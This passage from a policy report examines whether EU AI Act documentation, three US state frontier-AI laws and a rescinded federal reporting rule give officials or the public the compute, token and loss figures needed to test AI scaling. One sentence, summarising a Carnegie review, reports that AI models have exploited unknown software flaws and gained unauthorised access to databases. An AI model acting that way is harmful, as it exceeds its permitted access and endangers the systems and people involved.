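| Training energy | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |
| Compute for a sample inference task | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |

These are minimum levels of precision, and developers must also describe how they measured compute and energy. Hardware days are the number of chips multiplied by the days they ran. The fictional Run X, which used 100,000 H100 chips for 90 days, would appear as 9 × 10^6 H100 days.

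The AI Office can use this field to check the compute figure. At peak speed, 9 × 10^6 H100 days would produce about 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP, so a reported 2.7 × 10^26 implies that the chips averaged 35 per cent of their peak, which is typical. A result of 5 or 90 per cent would suggest that there is a mistake or that the two fields cover different periods.

The compute figure that national authorities receive is nearly useless as scaling evidence, because rounding to a power of ten can hide a halving of the scaling exponent. The energy figure they receive may be more helpful. Suppose Run X used 3.0 × 10^5 megawatt-hours and the developer's previous run, at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, used 1.3 × 10^5. Both runs have the same order of magnitude in compute, but Run X used 2.3 times as much energy, close to the true compute ratio of 2.25. Comparing energy use works only if the developer used the same kind of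 chips at about the same efficiency both times, and developers often change chips between generations.

### What the form lacks

Even the AI Office's version of the documentation contains only part of what an outsider would need to test whether loss is falling as the scaling law predicts.

| Quantity needed | What the form provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The total | The number active on each token |
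| Tokens | The size of the training data | Repeated text, and a split between pretraining and post-training |
| Compute by stage | One total | Every stage |
| Loss on a fixed held-out text | Nothing | The loss and the loss curve |
| Smaller runs | Nothing | All of them |
| A prior prediction | Nothing | Planned compute and expected loss |
| Changes of recipe | Descriptions of the design, training process and data | A comparison with the previous model, and a small run with the old recipe |

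The token field is not a reliable measure of how many tokens the model processed, because it is meant for the size of the data. The Commission's example model was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its developer could reasonably enter either 61 billion or 10 trillion. The data term of the 2022 formula would be about four times as large with 61 billion as with 10 trillion. Developers may also choose the unit, and the form's examples include documents, images and hours of video as well as tokens.

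Reporting compute as a single total can make scaling appear to slow when it hasn't. In the earlier invented project, the total under the Commission's counting rules was 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, including 2.7 × 10^26 for pretraining. An official who put the total into the scaling law would forecast a reducible loss about 4 per cent too low. If the next model used as much compute on its other stages as on pretraining, the forecast would be about 10 per cent too low. The curve would then appear to bend by about 6 per cent, nearly as much as in the mild slowdown considered earlier, even if pretraining had gone exactly as planned. The compute figure may also not be accurate to the two digits given, since the guidelines accept a 30 per cent error margin and a developer will probably reuse the same estimate on the form.

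Comparing old and new versions of the form could partly make up for the missing breakdown. The Commission treats all of a developer's work on a model after its large pretraining run starts as part of the same model's life, so further training after release should raise the total. If a later version of the form gave 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 3.6 × 10^26, the AI Office would know that the extra training took about 0.7 × 10^26 FLOP, but not how the original 3.6 × 10^26 was divided between stages.

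Loss appears on the form only in sample text that shows developers how to describe their training process. In the sample, a model learned to predict the next word "using the cross-entropy loss". A developer that followed this example would name the loss function without reporting the value the model reached.

The Act arguably covers loss anyway. Under Article 53, the technical documentation includes the training and testing process and the results of the model's evaluation, and loss on held-out text is a test result in the ordinary sense. However, the same provision refers to Annex XI for the minimum contents, and the Commission has announced that it will focus enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. A signatory that completes the form but leaves out its loss therefore runs little risk.

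The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before market release. This exempts many smaller runs, even those above the Commission's compute mark for a general-purpose model. A run at a thousandth of Run X's compute, for example, would still exceed that mark, at 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP. If a company sells a small model alongside a large one, it must document both. The pair could help outsiders fit a curve, but only if the developer trained the small model with the same recipe and did not distil it from the large one.

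The form also has a field for any models that the developer modified or fine-tuned to make the new one. The developer only has to list models already on the market, so it could leave out an unreleased parent model. It is also unclear whether the field covers distillation.

### What developers of the largest models must send unasked

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Companies allocate chips well before they train, so the guidelines call for an estimate of total compute before the large pretraining run begins. The notification must give that estimate to two significant figures and explain the method.

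The notification supplies half of a prior prediction, because it includes planned compute but doesn't have to include an expected loss. Run X's developer would report a planned 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP before training or soon after it began, and its form would later record the amount it used. The difference between the two figures could reveal that the developer had stopped pretraining half-way. But the notification's compute figure combines pretraining with later stages, and the guidelines set no rule for updating it if the developer's plans change after it has notified the Commission.

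The guidelines do mention scaling analyses, as evidence for developers seeking exemption from the extra duties. A developer may argue that its model is not among the most advanced even though it is above the threshold. It should then supply achieved or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission suggests scaling analyses as one basis for the forecasts. The Commission also strongly advises including the number of parameters, the number of training examples, and details of the data processing and training techniques. A company that advertises its model as the best in the world has no reason to make this argument, so the scaling evidence would mostly come from developers of weaker models. Benchmark forecasts also bear more on claim (b), about the link between loss and capability, than on claim (a), about loss itself.

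The Code's safety chapter, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), also requires signatories whose models pose systemic risk to send the AI Office a Model Report before release. According to the law firm BCLP's guide, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the report describes how the developer identified and analysed systemic risks. Developers must also consider outside developments in their risk assessment, including scaling laws and forecasts of algorithmic efficiency, compute, data and energy use, according to another law firm's summary, Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code*.

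A developer could therefore include its own loss forecasts in a Model Report, for example to support a claim about its next model's capabilities. It could also satisfy a duty to consider outside developments by citing published research. The safety chapter may bring some scaling evidence to the AI Office, but it gives little reason to expect the same figures from every developer.

### Who may ask for the form

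Developers don't routinely send the completed form to the AI Office. The European Commission's page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists what they should submit: notifications, requests to reassess a model's status, reports of serious incidents, safety frameworks with Model Reports, and compliance plans from companies that have not signed the Code. The AI Office has to request the form, stating a legal basis and a purpose, and may ask only for the items it strictly needs for its tasks at the time. National authorities can get their versions only through the AI Office.

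According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may ask a developer for documentation, and any additional information it needs, to assess whether the developer is complying with the Act. It may also ask on behalf of the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, if the panel gives good reasons and needs the information for its tasks.

*Article 78* of the EU AI Act requires officials who receive the figures to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, and to delete the data as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose. This makes it harder to build a scaling curve, which needs figures from several generations of models. The AI Office could ask a signatory for its old forms again, since signatories must keep them for ten years, but it would have to justify each request separately.

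The Commission may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed to protect it. Researchers, journalists and investors have no comparable right of access. The Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of what they document.

### Could an argument about scaling justify a request?

Officials could ask for scaling evidence only if it bore on a question they had the power to investigate. A dispute between researchers about diminishing returns would not give them grounds to ask, because a developer breaks no rule by training a disappointing model.

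The Commission would have the clearest reason to ask for scaling evidence if a developer used a scaling analysis to argue that its model was not among the most advanced. To judge the argument, the Commission might need to know which runs the developer had fitted and how well its forecasting method had worked before. A developer might also claim in its risk assessment that falling returns to scale would keep its next model from gaining a dangerous ability. The AI Office would then have a good reason to ask for the loss curve behind the claim, since its judgement of the developer's compliance could depend on it.

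The scientific panel might provide another way to get compute figures for each training stage. It can alert the Commission to a model below 10^25 FLOP that is as capable as the most advanced ones, and the Commission must adjust the threshold when technology changes. Evidence that developers now gain more from post-training than from pretraining would be directly relevant to both the alerts and the threshold. The panel could argue that it needed the figures to advise on both, but it would have to show that the request was necessary and proportionate. A general wish to review the threshold would probably be too vague.

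In each case, officials would receive the evidence and keep it confidential. The Commission must give reasons when it accepts or rejects a developer's claim that its model poses no systemic risk. A published version of such a decision might show whether officials found a scaling forecast credible, but outsiders could not check the officials' reasoning against the data.

### What the public summary reveals about data volume

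The training-content summary is the only document that everyone can read. Developers must publish it for both open and closed models, using the European Commission's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content*. In it, they list the sources of their data, such as public datasets, private datasets, web pages, user data and synthetic data. They also give the size of the data for each type of content, such as text or video, but only, in the Commission's words, "within broad ranges".

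The Commission chose these levels of detail partly to protect trade secrets. The Act's preamble calls for a summary that is comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed. Such a summary may be enough for a copyright holder who wants to know whether a developer used a particular kind of source.

Broad ranges are too coarse for scaling evidence. If a range spans a factor of ten, a developer could increase its text almost tenfold without changing its answer. Under the 2022 formula, that would nearly halve the part of the loss that comes from limited data. The summary could show that a developer had added synthetic data or video since its last model, which would suggest that the recipe had changed, but not by how much.

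In March 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported an AI Office official's complaint that larger developers had been hesitant to share information, including through the mandatory summary. The Commission had no power to fine them at that point.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. According to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), the Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had sent more than 30 AI companies requests for information about model safety and security, and about copyright.

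Accounts differ on the day the AI Office sent its first requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August, but that can't be the sending date, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

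TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports an October interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief. She said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about twenty had received questions about copyright and their training data. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

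According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the Commission sought safety evidence on how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Mondaq reports that the copyright requests went to companies that had neither published a training-content summary nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. The requests could therefore lead more companies to publish summaries, which give the size of training data in broad ranges. Officials and lawyers have not mentioned compute or loss among the subjects of the requests.

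The AI Office titled the letters "Simple request for information", but developers of general-purpose models must answer a request under Article 91. A developer that ignores one, or gives incorrect or misleading answers, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The threat of a fine makes a compute figure on the form more credible than one in a company blog post. The requests did not imply that any recipient had broken the law. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that the Commission was still reviewing the replies.

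Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the Code's signatories. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, so neither committed to the Model Documentation Form at that time. Such companies have to show by other means that they meet Annex XI, and the guidelines suggest comparing their measures with the Code's point by point. They may also face more requests for information. If a company records its compute in a different format, comparisons could be harder even if it complies fully.

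Models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This later deadline applies to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but not to GPT-5, which came out a few days after the cutoff. The AI Office may therefore lack complete documentation for GPT-4.5 until August 2027, although the comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is the most disputed in the scaling debate.

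### What the Commission could add without a new law

Article 53 lets the Commission set methods for measuring compute and energy, so that developers' documentation is comparable and verifiable. It would do this through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. Such an act could specify how to treat synthetic data and active parameters, and perhaps define separate stages of training. Without one, developers describe their own methods on the form.

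The second, broader power lets the Commission amend Annex XI "in light of evolving technological developments". The Commission could argue that loss on a common text, compute by stage and a few smaller runs are now needed to understand how capable a model is. Developers would probably object that these figures are among their most valuable secrets, and that the Act is meant to manage risk, not to settle arguments about progress.

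Even if an amendment were adopted, the figures would go into documentation that Article 78 keeps confidential. The public summary covers only training content, so the Commission could more easily extend its template to require finer ranges for data volume than to require loss.

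## Do the state laws in California, New York and Illinois produce usable scaling data?

The frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish reports, but the reports don't have to include a compute figure, a token count or a loss. The EU, by contrast, requires developers to record their compute but keeps the record confidential.

### What developers must publish under SB 53

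The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which it calls frontier models. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train one. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their safety framework. Catastrophic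 risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A system card, the document that many developers already publish with a new model, satisfies the duty if it covers these items.

The list includes none of the quantities needed to test the scaling law. The law encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in their reports, but that helps little unless more companies release loss figures, as OpenAI and Microsoft have.

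A large developer must also publish its safety framework, which explains how it sets capability thresholds and how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. The developer could base that decision on an increase in training compute, but readers would then learn only the rule, not the amounts of compute used.

Some information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days. A summary might mention a scaling forecast that the developer relied on, but only officials with a specific need to know would see it, and these documents are exempt from the state's public records law. The office's annual reports,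 which begin in 2027, will cover only incidents, in anonymised and aggregated form.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These redaction rules currently make little difference to scaling data, because a developer can leave out its compute without redacting anything.

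California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.5 per cent of the $200 million that Epoch AI uses as an illustrative pretraining cost for GPT-4.5. SB 1047, a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, tied penalties to the cost of compute. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the maximum as 10 per cent of that cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, or $20 million and $60 million for the same run. A court would have had to establish what the run cost, so a penalty case might have put a compute estimate on the public record.

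SB 53 prohibits materially false statements, but only about catastrophic risk, a developer's management of it, or a large developer's compliance with its own framework. A wrong loss figure in a system card would therefore probably break this rule only if the developer used it to argue that a model was safe. ARI, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

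The whistleblower rules could in principle expose a developer that hid a model's compute to escape the law. But SB 53's protections cover employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The employees who know the compute figure are more likely to be those running the training cluster, and they would have to rely on California's older, general whistleblower law.

### What an outsider learns from the fact that a model is covered

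A reader who knows that SB 53 covers a model knows that its training compute exceeded 10^26 FLOP, but not by how much. The total also combines pretraining with later stages. In the earlier invented project, Run X's developer would count 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP under SB 53, including 2.7 × 10^26 for pretraining. Another developer could reach 1.1 × 10^26 with 0.6 × 10^26 for pretraining and 0.5 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning. SB 53 would cover both models, although by the 2022 formula the 4.5-fold difference in pretraining compute would make Run X's reducible loss about 20 per cent lower. Coverage also doesn't show how much compute a developer added between two successive covered models.

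Readers may not know that a model is covered, because the transparency report doesn't have to say that the model exceeds the threshold, and a developer may publish the same kind of system card for a smaller one. Outsiders therefore had to estimate compute to work out whom the law covered. When the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, described the law in October 2025, outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded 10^26 FLOP, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI.

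It is equally hard to conclude anything from a model's absence. The Carnegie Endowment noted that DeepSeek's latest models at the time would fall below the threshold, and that better algorithms could put more capable models below it too. A small model distilled from Run X's model with a tenth of the compute would probably also be exempt, because the statutory count doesn't mention a parent model's compute. The public could then receive a report on a little-used model but none on the one most people use.

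SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". The department must consider, among other factors, whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. Outsiders can't easily check a compute threshold while developers keep their compute private, so the department could reasonably tell the legislature that developers should publish the figure. But recommending new fields in the transparency report would go somewhat beyond its formal task of recommending changes to definitions.

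### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law-firm alert. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Both states copied most of California's wording.

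| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue line for extra duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Compute, tokens or loss in the public report | Not required | Not required | Not required |
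| Public list of large developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's original version gave compute a larger role. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says it applied to models above 10^26 operations whose compute also cost more than $100 million. The rewrite replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Outsiders can check revenue more easily than compute, so the change probably makes it clearer which companies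 have extra duties, but it also removed a reason to establish what a training run cost.

The public lists of large developers add a little information. They depend on a disclosure statement that the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires from large developers before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. Because developing a model triggers the requirement, a company could appear on the list while its first training run above 10^26 operations was still under way. But it could also appear because its revenue had just passed $500 million, years after it trained such a model, and the list would not distinguish the two cases.

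New York's statement is useful mainly for what officials could add to it. It must contain "all the information required by the office" that administers the Act, a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would promote safety and transparency in line with the Act's purpose. The codified version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), still contains both the disclosure and the rulemaking sections.

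New York may be able to require compute and loss figures without a new law. A supporter could cite the Act's findings that public trust would benefit from more information about frontier capabilities and that transparency can advance competition. A developer could reply that the rulemaking section's examples are follow-up information about incidents, plans for sharing information, and safety frameworks, none of which resembles a loss curve. It could also argue that permission to "consider" a requirement is weaker than permission to impose one. The developer's argument seems stronger against requiring loss figures than compute figures, since the Act already depends on a compute count and the office has an obvious interest in checking it.

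Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also lets the state's emergency management agency decide what the disclosure statement must contain. Companies must renew the statement every year, compared with every two years in New York. The Act requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". That would make scaling figures easy to collect and compare if the reports included them.

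The main new requirement in Illinois is a yearly audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party to check its compliance with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency reports. The auditor gets access to all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and make no copies. The developer then publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report.

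An auditor has no reason to check a loss curve, because the section doesn't require one. The auditor might need compute records to decide whether the developer correctly treated a model just below 10^26 operations as exempt. The report must describe the nature of the information the auditor reviewed, so the public might learn that the auditor had seen a compute log, but not what was in it. The state might not learn much more, because the copy the developer must send to officials is also redacted.

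### Counting data points under AB 2013

California's AB 2013 comes closest to requiring one of the missing quantities. *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), in AGORA's archive of AI laws, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a summary of the datasets they used. The law has no compute threshold and applies to systems released since 1 January 2022 that the public in California can use, so it covers far more companies than SB 53. The summary must include "the number of data points", but developers may give this "in general ranges" and estimate it for datasets that keep changing.

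The Act doesn't limit how wide a range may be or define a data point. If a developer reported 10 billion documents, and documents averaged between 500 and 2,000 tokens, the total would be between 5 trillion and 20 trillion tokens. By the 2022 formula, the loss due to limited text would be about a third lower at the top of that range than at the bottom. The count also includes data for fine-tuning, testing and validation, because the Act counts these as training. Like the data field on the EU's form, the count may leave out repeated text.

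Other items in the summary reveal changes in the training recipe better than changes in scale. Developers must say whether they used synthetic data, how they cleaned or modified the datasets, when they collected the data and when they first used it. As with the EU's public summary, an outsider could see that a developer had started using synthetic data, but not how much it used.

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in late 2025 over disclosure requirements that include a token count, even though companies can give the count in broad ranges. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), xAI claims that the number of data points it uses, including tokens, is a trade secret, and that forcing it to publish the number amounts to taking its property without compensation. xAI also relies on the constitutional protection of free speech. LawAI, a legal research group, sees weighty principles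 on both sides, because secret methods give companies a legitimate competitive edge and the public has many unanswered questions about services it increasingly depends on.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the federal district court refused to suspend the law while the case continues and that xAI appealed. According to the trade news site PPC Land, the court accepted that xAI had the right to sue but found its property claim too abstract, because the company had to show that the particular information it would disclose was a trade secret. CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, wrote in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that it expected a ruling on the appeal later that year and that OpenAI and Anthropic were already working to comply.

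The court's reasoning only modestly supports requiring developers to disclose scaling data. A developer will find it hard to show that a range such as "more than a trillion tokens" is a valuable secret. It would have a much more concrete argument for protecting exact token counts, compute to two significant figures and losses for several smaller runs, since a rival could use those numbers to plan its own training.

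### Why the laws target catastrophic risk

The legislators were trying to protect the public, not to find out whether scaling still works. In SB 53's findings, they say that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks through hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and that not all developers report consistently enough to protect the public. They wanted to monitor frontier developers without burdening smaller companies. They use compute only to select which companies to regulate, much as Heim and Koessler recommend.

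The veto of SB 1047 also shaped SB 53. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group, whose *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach to reduce material risks while leaving room for innovation. A California Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Another Assembly analysis describes a draft of SB 53 that required yearly independent audits starting in 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement from the final law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's duties before training and its requirement to disclose testing.

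Daniel Didech, the Illinois bill's House sponsor, gave a similar reason. The Daily Herald quotes him comparing AI with automobiles, electricity and air travel, for which governments built safeguards so that people could trust the technology. A public safety argument naturally supports requiring risk assessments and incident reports, but it supports requiring loss figures only if someone shows that they are relevant to risk.

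The laws probably bear on the question of scaling, because the threshold in all three is based on the assumption that compute is a reasonable guide to capability. California must review that assumption every year. Without compute and loss figures, its Department of Technology will have to rely on outside estimates or on whatever developers choose to tell it.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment review of SB 53 a year after it passed, provides another reason. It reports that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed have since been documented, including models that exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to databases. It recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The review's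 summary doesn't list compute or loss among the priorities, but both would help with the last one. If AI systems were speeding up research, developers would reach the same loss with less compute in each generation, and a record of both figures would show it. One author has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which helps administer the law, and another to Anthropic, which is subject to it.

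### How small an amendment would do

An amendment to SB 53 could add three items to the seven that every transparency report must contain:

- the computing power used for the original training run and, separately, for each later stage, to two significant figures;
- the number of parameters, in total and active per token, and the number of tokens processed in the original training run;
- the loss at the end of the original training run, in bits per byte, on a held-out text that the Department of Technology designates.

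That is fewer than 80 words. The compute item would take developers little work because the statutory count already separates the original run from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer near the threshold must add up these stages anyway to learn whether the law applies. The loss item would take more preparation because somebody has to write the test text and keep it secret.

The amendment would also have to change the clauses around the list. Under the current redaction rule, a developer could call all three figures trade secrets and disclose only that it withheld them. The legislature could exclude the figures from that rule, or let developers redact them publicly if they send them to the state in full. It would also need to extend the ban on false statements to the new figures. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller company could omit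 the figures without risking a fine.

Developers publish the transparency report when they release a model, which is too late for a forecast dated before training. To get such a forecast, California's legislature would have to revive the pre-training duty it dropped after SB 1047. New York and Illinois could use the disclosure statements that large developers must file before developing a frontier model. Even so, the first reports would yield only one data point per developer.

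Developers would probably disagree about such an amendment. OpenAI wants all developers to adopt its measure of loss. It also endorsed SB 315 and published a governance framework designed to fit all three state laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. xAI, however, is in court over a token count.

States copy one another's laws, so a change in one state could spread to others. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, but it also notes that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

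## What did the US federal compute-reporting rule ask for, and what has followed it?

Under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, the federal government began requiring developers to report on their largest training runs, almost two years before California passed SB 53. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and nothing mandatory has replaced it.

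### Section 4.2 of the order

The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties. The first fell on companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to. They had to report, on an ongoing basis:

- their current and planned training activities, and how they protected training from sophisticated attackers;
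- who owned and held the model's parameters, and how they protected those;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response.

Second, anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

A dual-use foundation model is a general model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is good at, or could easily be modified to be good at, tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Nobody can be sure before training whether a model will fit that description, so the order used compute as a stand-in. Until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences.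 The duty to report computing clusters applied to machines in a single data centre, linked by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

A cluster of that size could in theory finish a 10^26 run in under 12 days, or in about 33 days at 35 per cent utilisation. The order didn't specify a number format, so the cluster used for the fictional Run X could be exempt or reportable. Its 100,000 H100 chips have a combined peak of 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which is 1 per cent below the threshold, and about twice that on 8-bit numbers.

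Section 4.2 also required Commerce to propose rules making US cloud companies report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that might help with cyberattacks. Each report would have had to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the run. This would have given officials a source other than the developer, but only for foreign customers and without a figure for the compute used.

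### Why a defence production law?

Congress had not passed a law on AI reporting, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act lets the president demand information, reports and records from companies, inspect their premises and take sworn testimony. It expressly covers studies of whether US industry can support the national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, a Commerce Department agency, already used the Act to survey critical industries.

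The federal rule had a different purpose from the state laws. In its 2024 proposal (Federal Register, 2024), the bureau argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software would need the most capable models to stay competitive. It said the government therefore needed to know how many US companies were building such models, what the models were like, and whether it should act to stimulate their development. The government also wanted to know whether the models were reliable, whether they were hard to sabotage, and whether adversaries could misuse them.

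A question about returns to scale fits this purpose well. The bureau's surveys usually cover research spending, investment, production and financial performance. An official deciding whether the government should support the development of larger models would want to know whether larger models are still worth building.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

The bureau proposed to make the order's ongoing reporting duty quarterly. Any US company or other US person would have to email the bureau by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, acquiring a large cluster, or planning to do either within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify one. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm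 that for seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

Suppose Run X was due to start on 1 June. Its developer would have had to include the run in the notice due on 15 January. If the bureau had sent its questions promptly, it would have had the answers by February or March, well before training began. The developer would have had to disclose any later change of plans in its next quarterly report. No other duty covered so far gives officials such regular notice of runs before they start, which is when a scaling forecast is most useful.

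The proposal also raised the networking-speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second, dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre, and left biological models to a separate survey. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as the 6*ND* rule does.

Another change could have exempted some models. The order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whereas the proposed rule covered any *training run* above that figure. In the earlier example, a developer reaches 1.1 × 10^26 operations only if pretraining and reinforcement learning count together. The order clearly covered the resulting model. The proposal defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data", which leaves it unclear whether the two stages would count as one process or two. If they counted as two, neither would reach the threshold,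 and the developer would have had nothing to report. This gap would have grown as developers move compute into later training.

### Scaling evidence, or a list of large runs?

As written, the rule would have produced a confidential list of large runs, with security arrangements and red-team results attached. The notice had to identify a run but didn't have to give its compute. The bureau's questions had to cover the order's three subjects, plus other information about safety, reliability or national security. Compute by stage, parameters, tokens and loss were not among the required subjects.

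But the questions "may not be limited to" those topics, so the bureau could have asked for every quantity an outsider needs without amending the rule. Its questions about training activities might also have covered the smaller runs behind a forecast, which use far fewer than 10^26 operations. The bureau might not have asked for any of this, though. The government didn't need a scaling curve to check that a company guarded its model well, and the first public reports of disappointing results from scaling appeared in November 2024, a month after the comment period closed.

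The cluster reports would have been more certain to be useful, because they bear on claim (c), that developers are running short of chips, power or money. A quarterly record of who owned how much computing power would have shown whether companies were still building clusters. Cluster size is a poor substitute for a compute figure in testing claim (a), about loss, because officials would not know how much of the chips' capacity was used.

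Outsiders would not have seen the reported information, because the Defense Production Act forbids the government to publish it unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. A president seems unlikely to make that determination about a loss curve.

### What Commerce collected

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the bureau issued a mandatory survey, without waiting for the rule, to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The survey covered the subjects in section 4.2, and later quarterly reports would have needed to include only additions and changes.

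The bureau estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters. It noted that the model threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". The survey answers therefore probably covered plans, clusters and security more than finished runs above 10^26 operations.

*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) was still a proposed rule when AGORA copied it in mid-November 2024, and two months later Trump rescinded the order behind it. Commerce was left with one set of answers from early 2024 and no regular reports to compare them with. Even if those answers included compute figures, they could not show whether returns to scaling were falling.

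### What exists now

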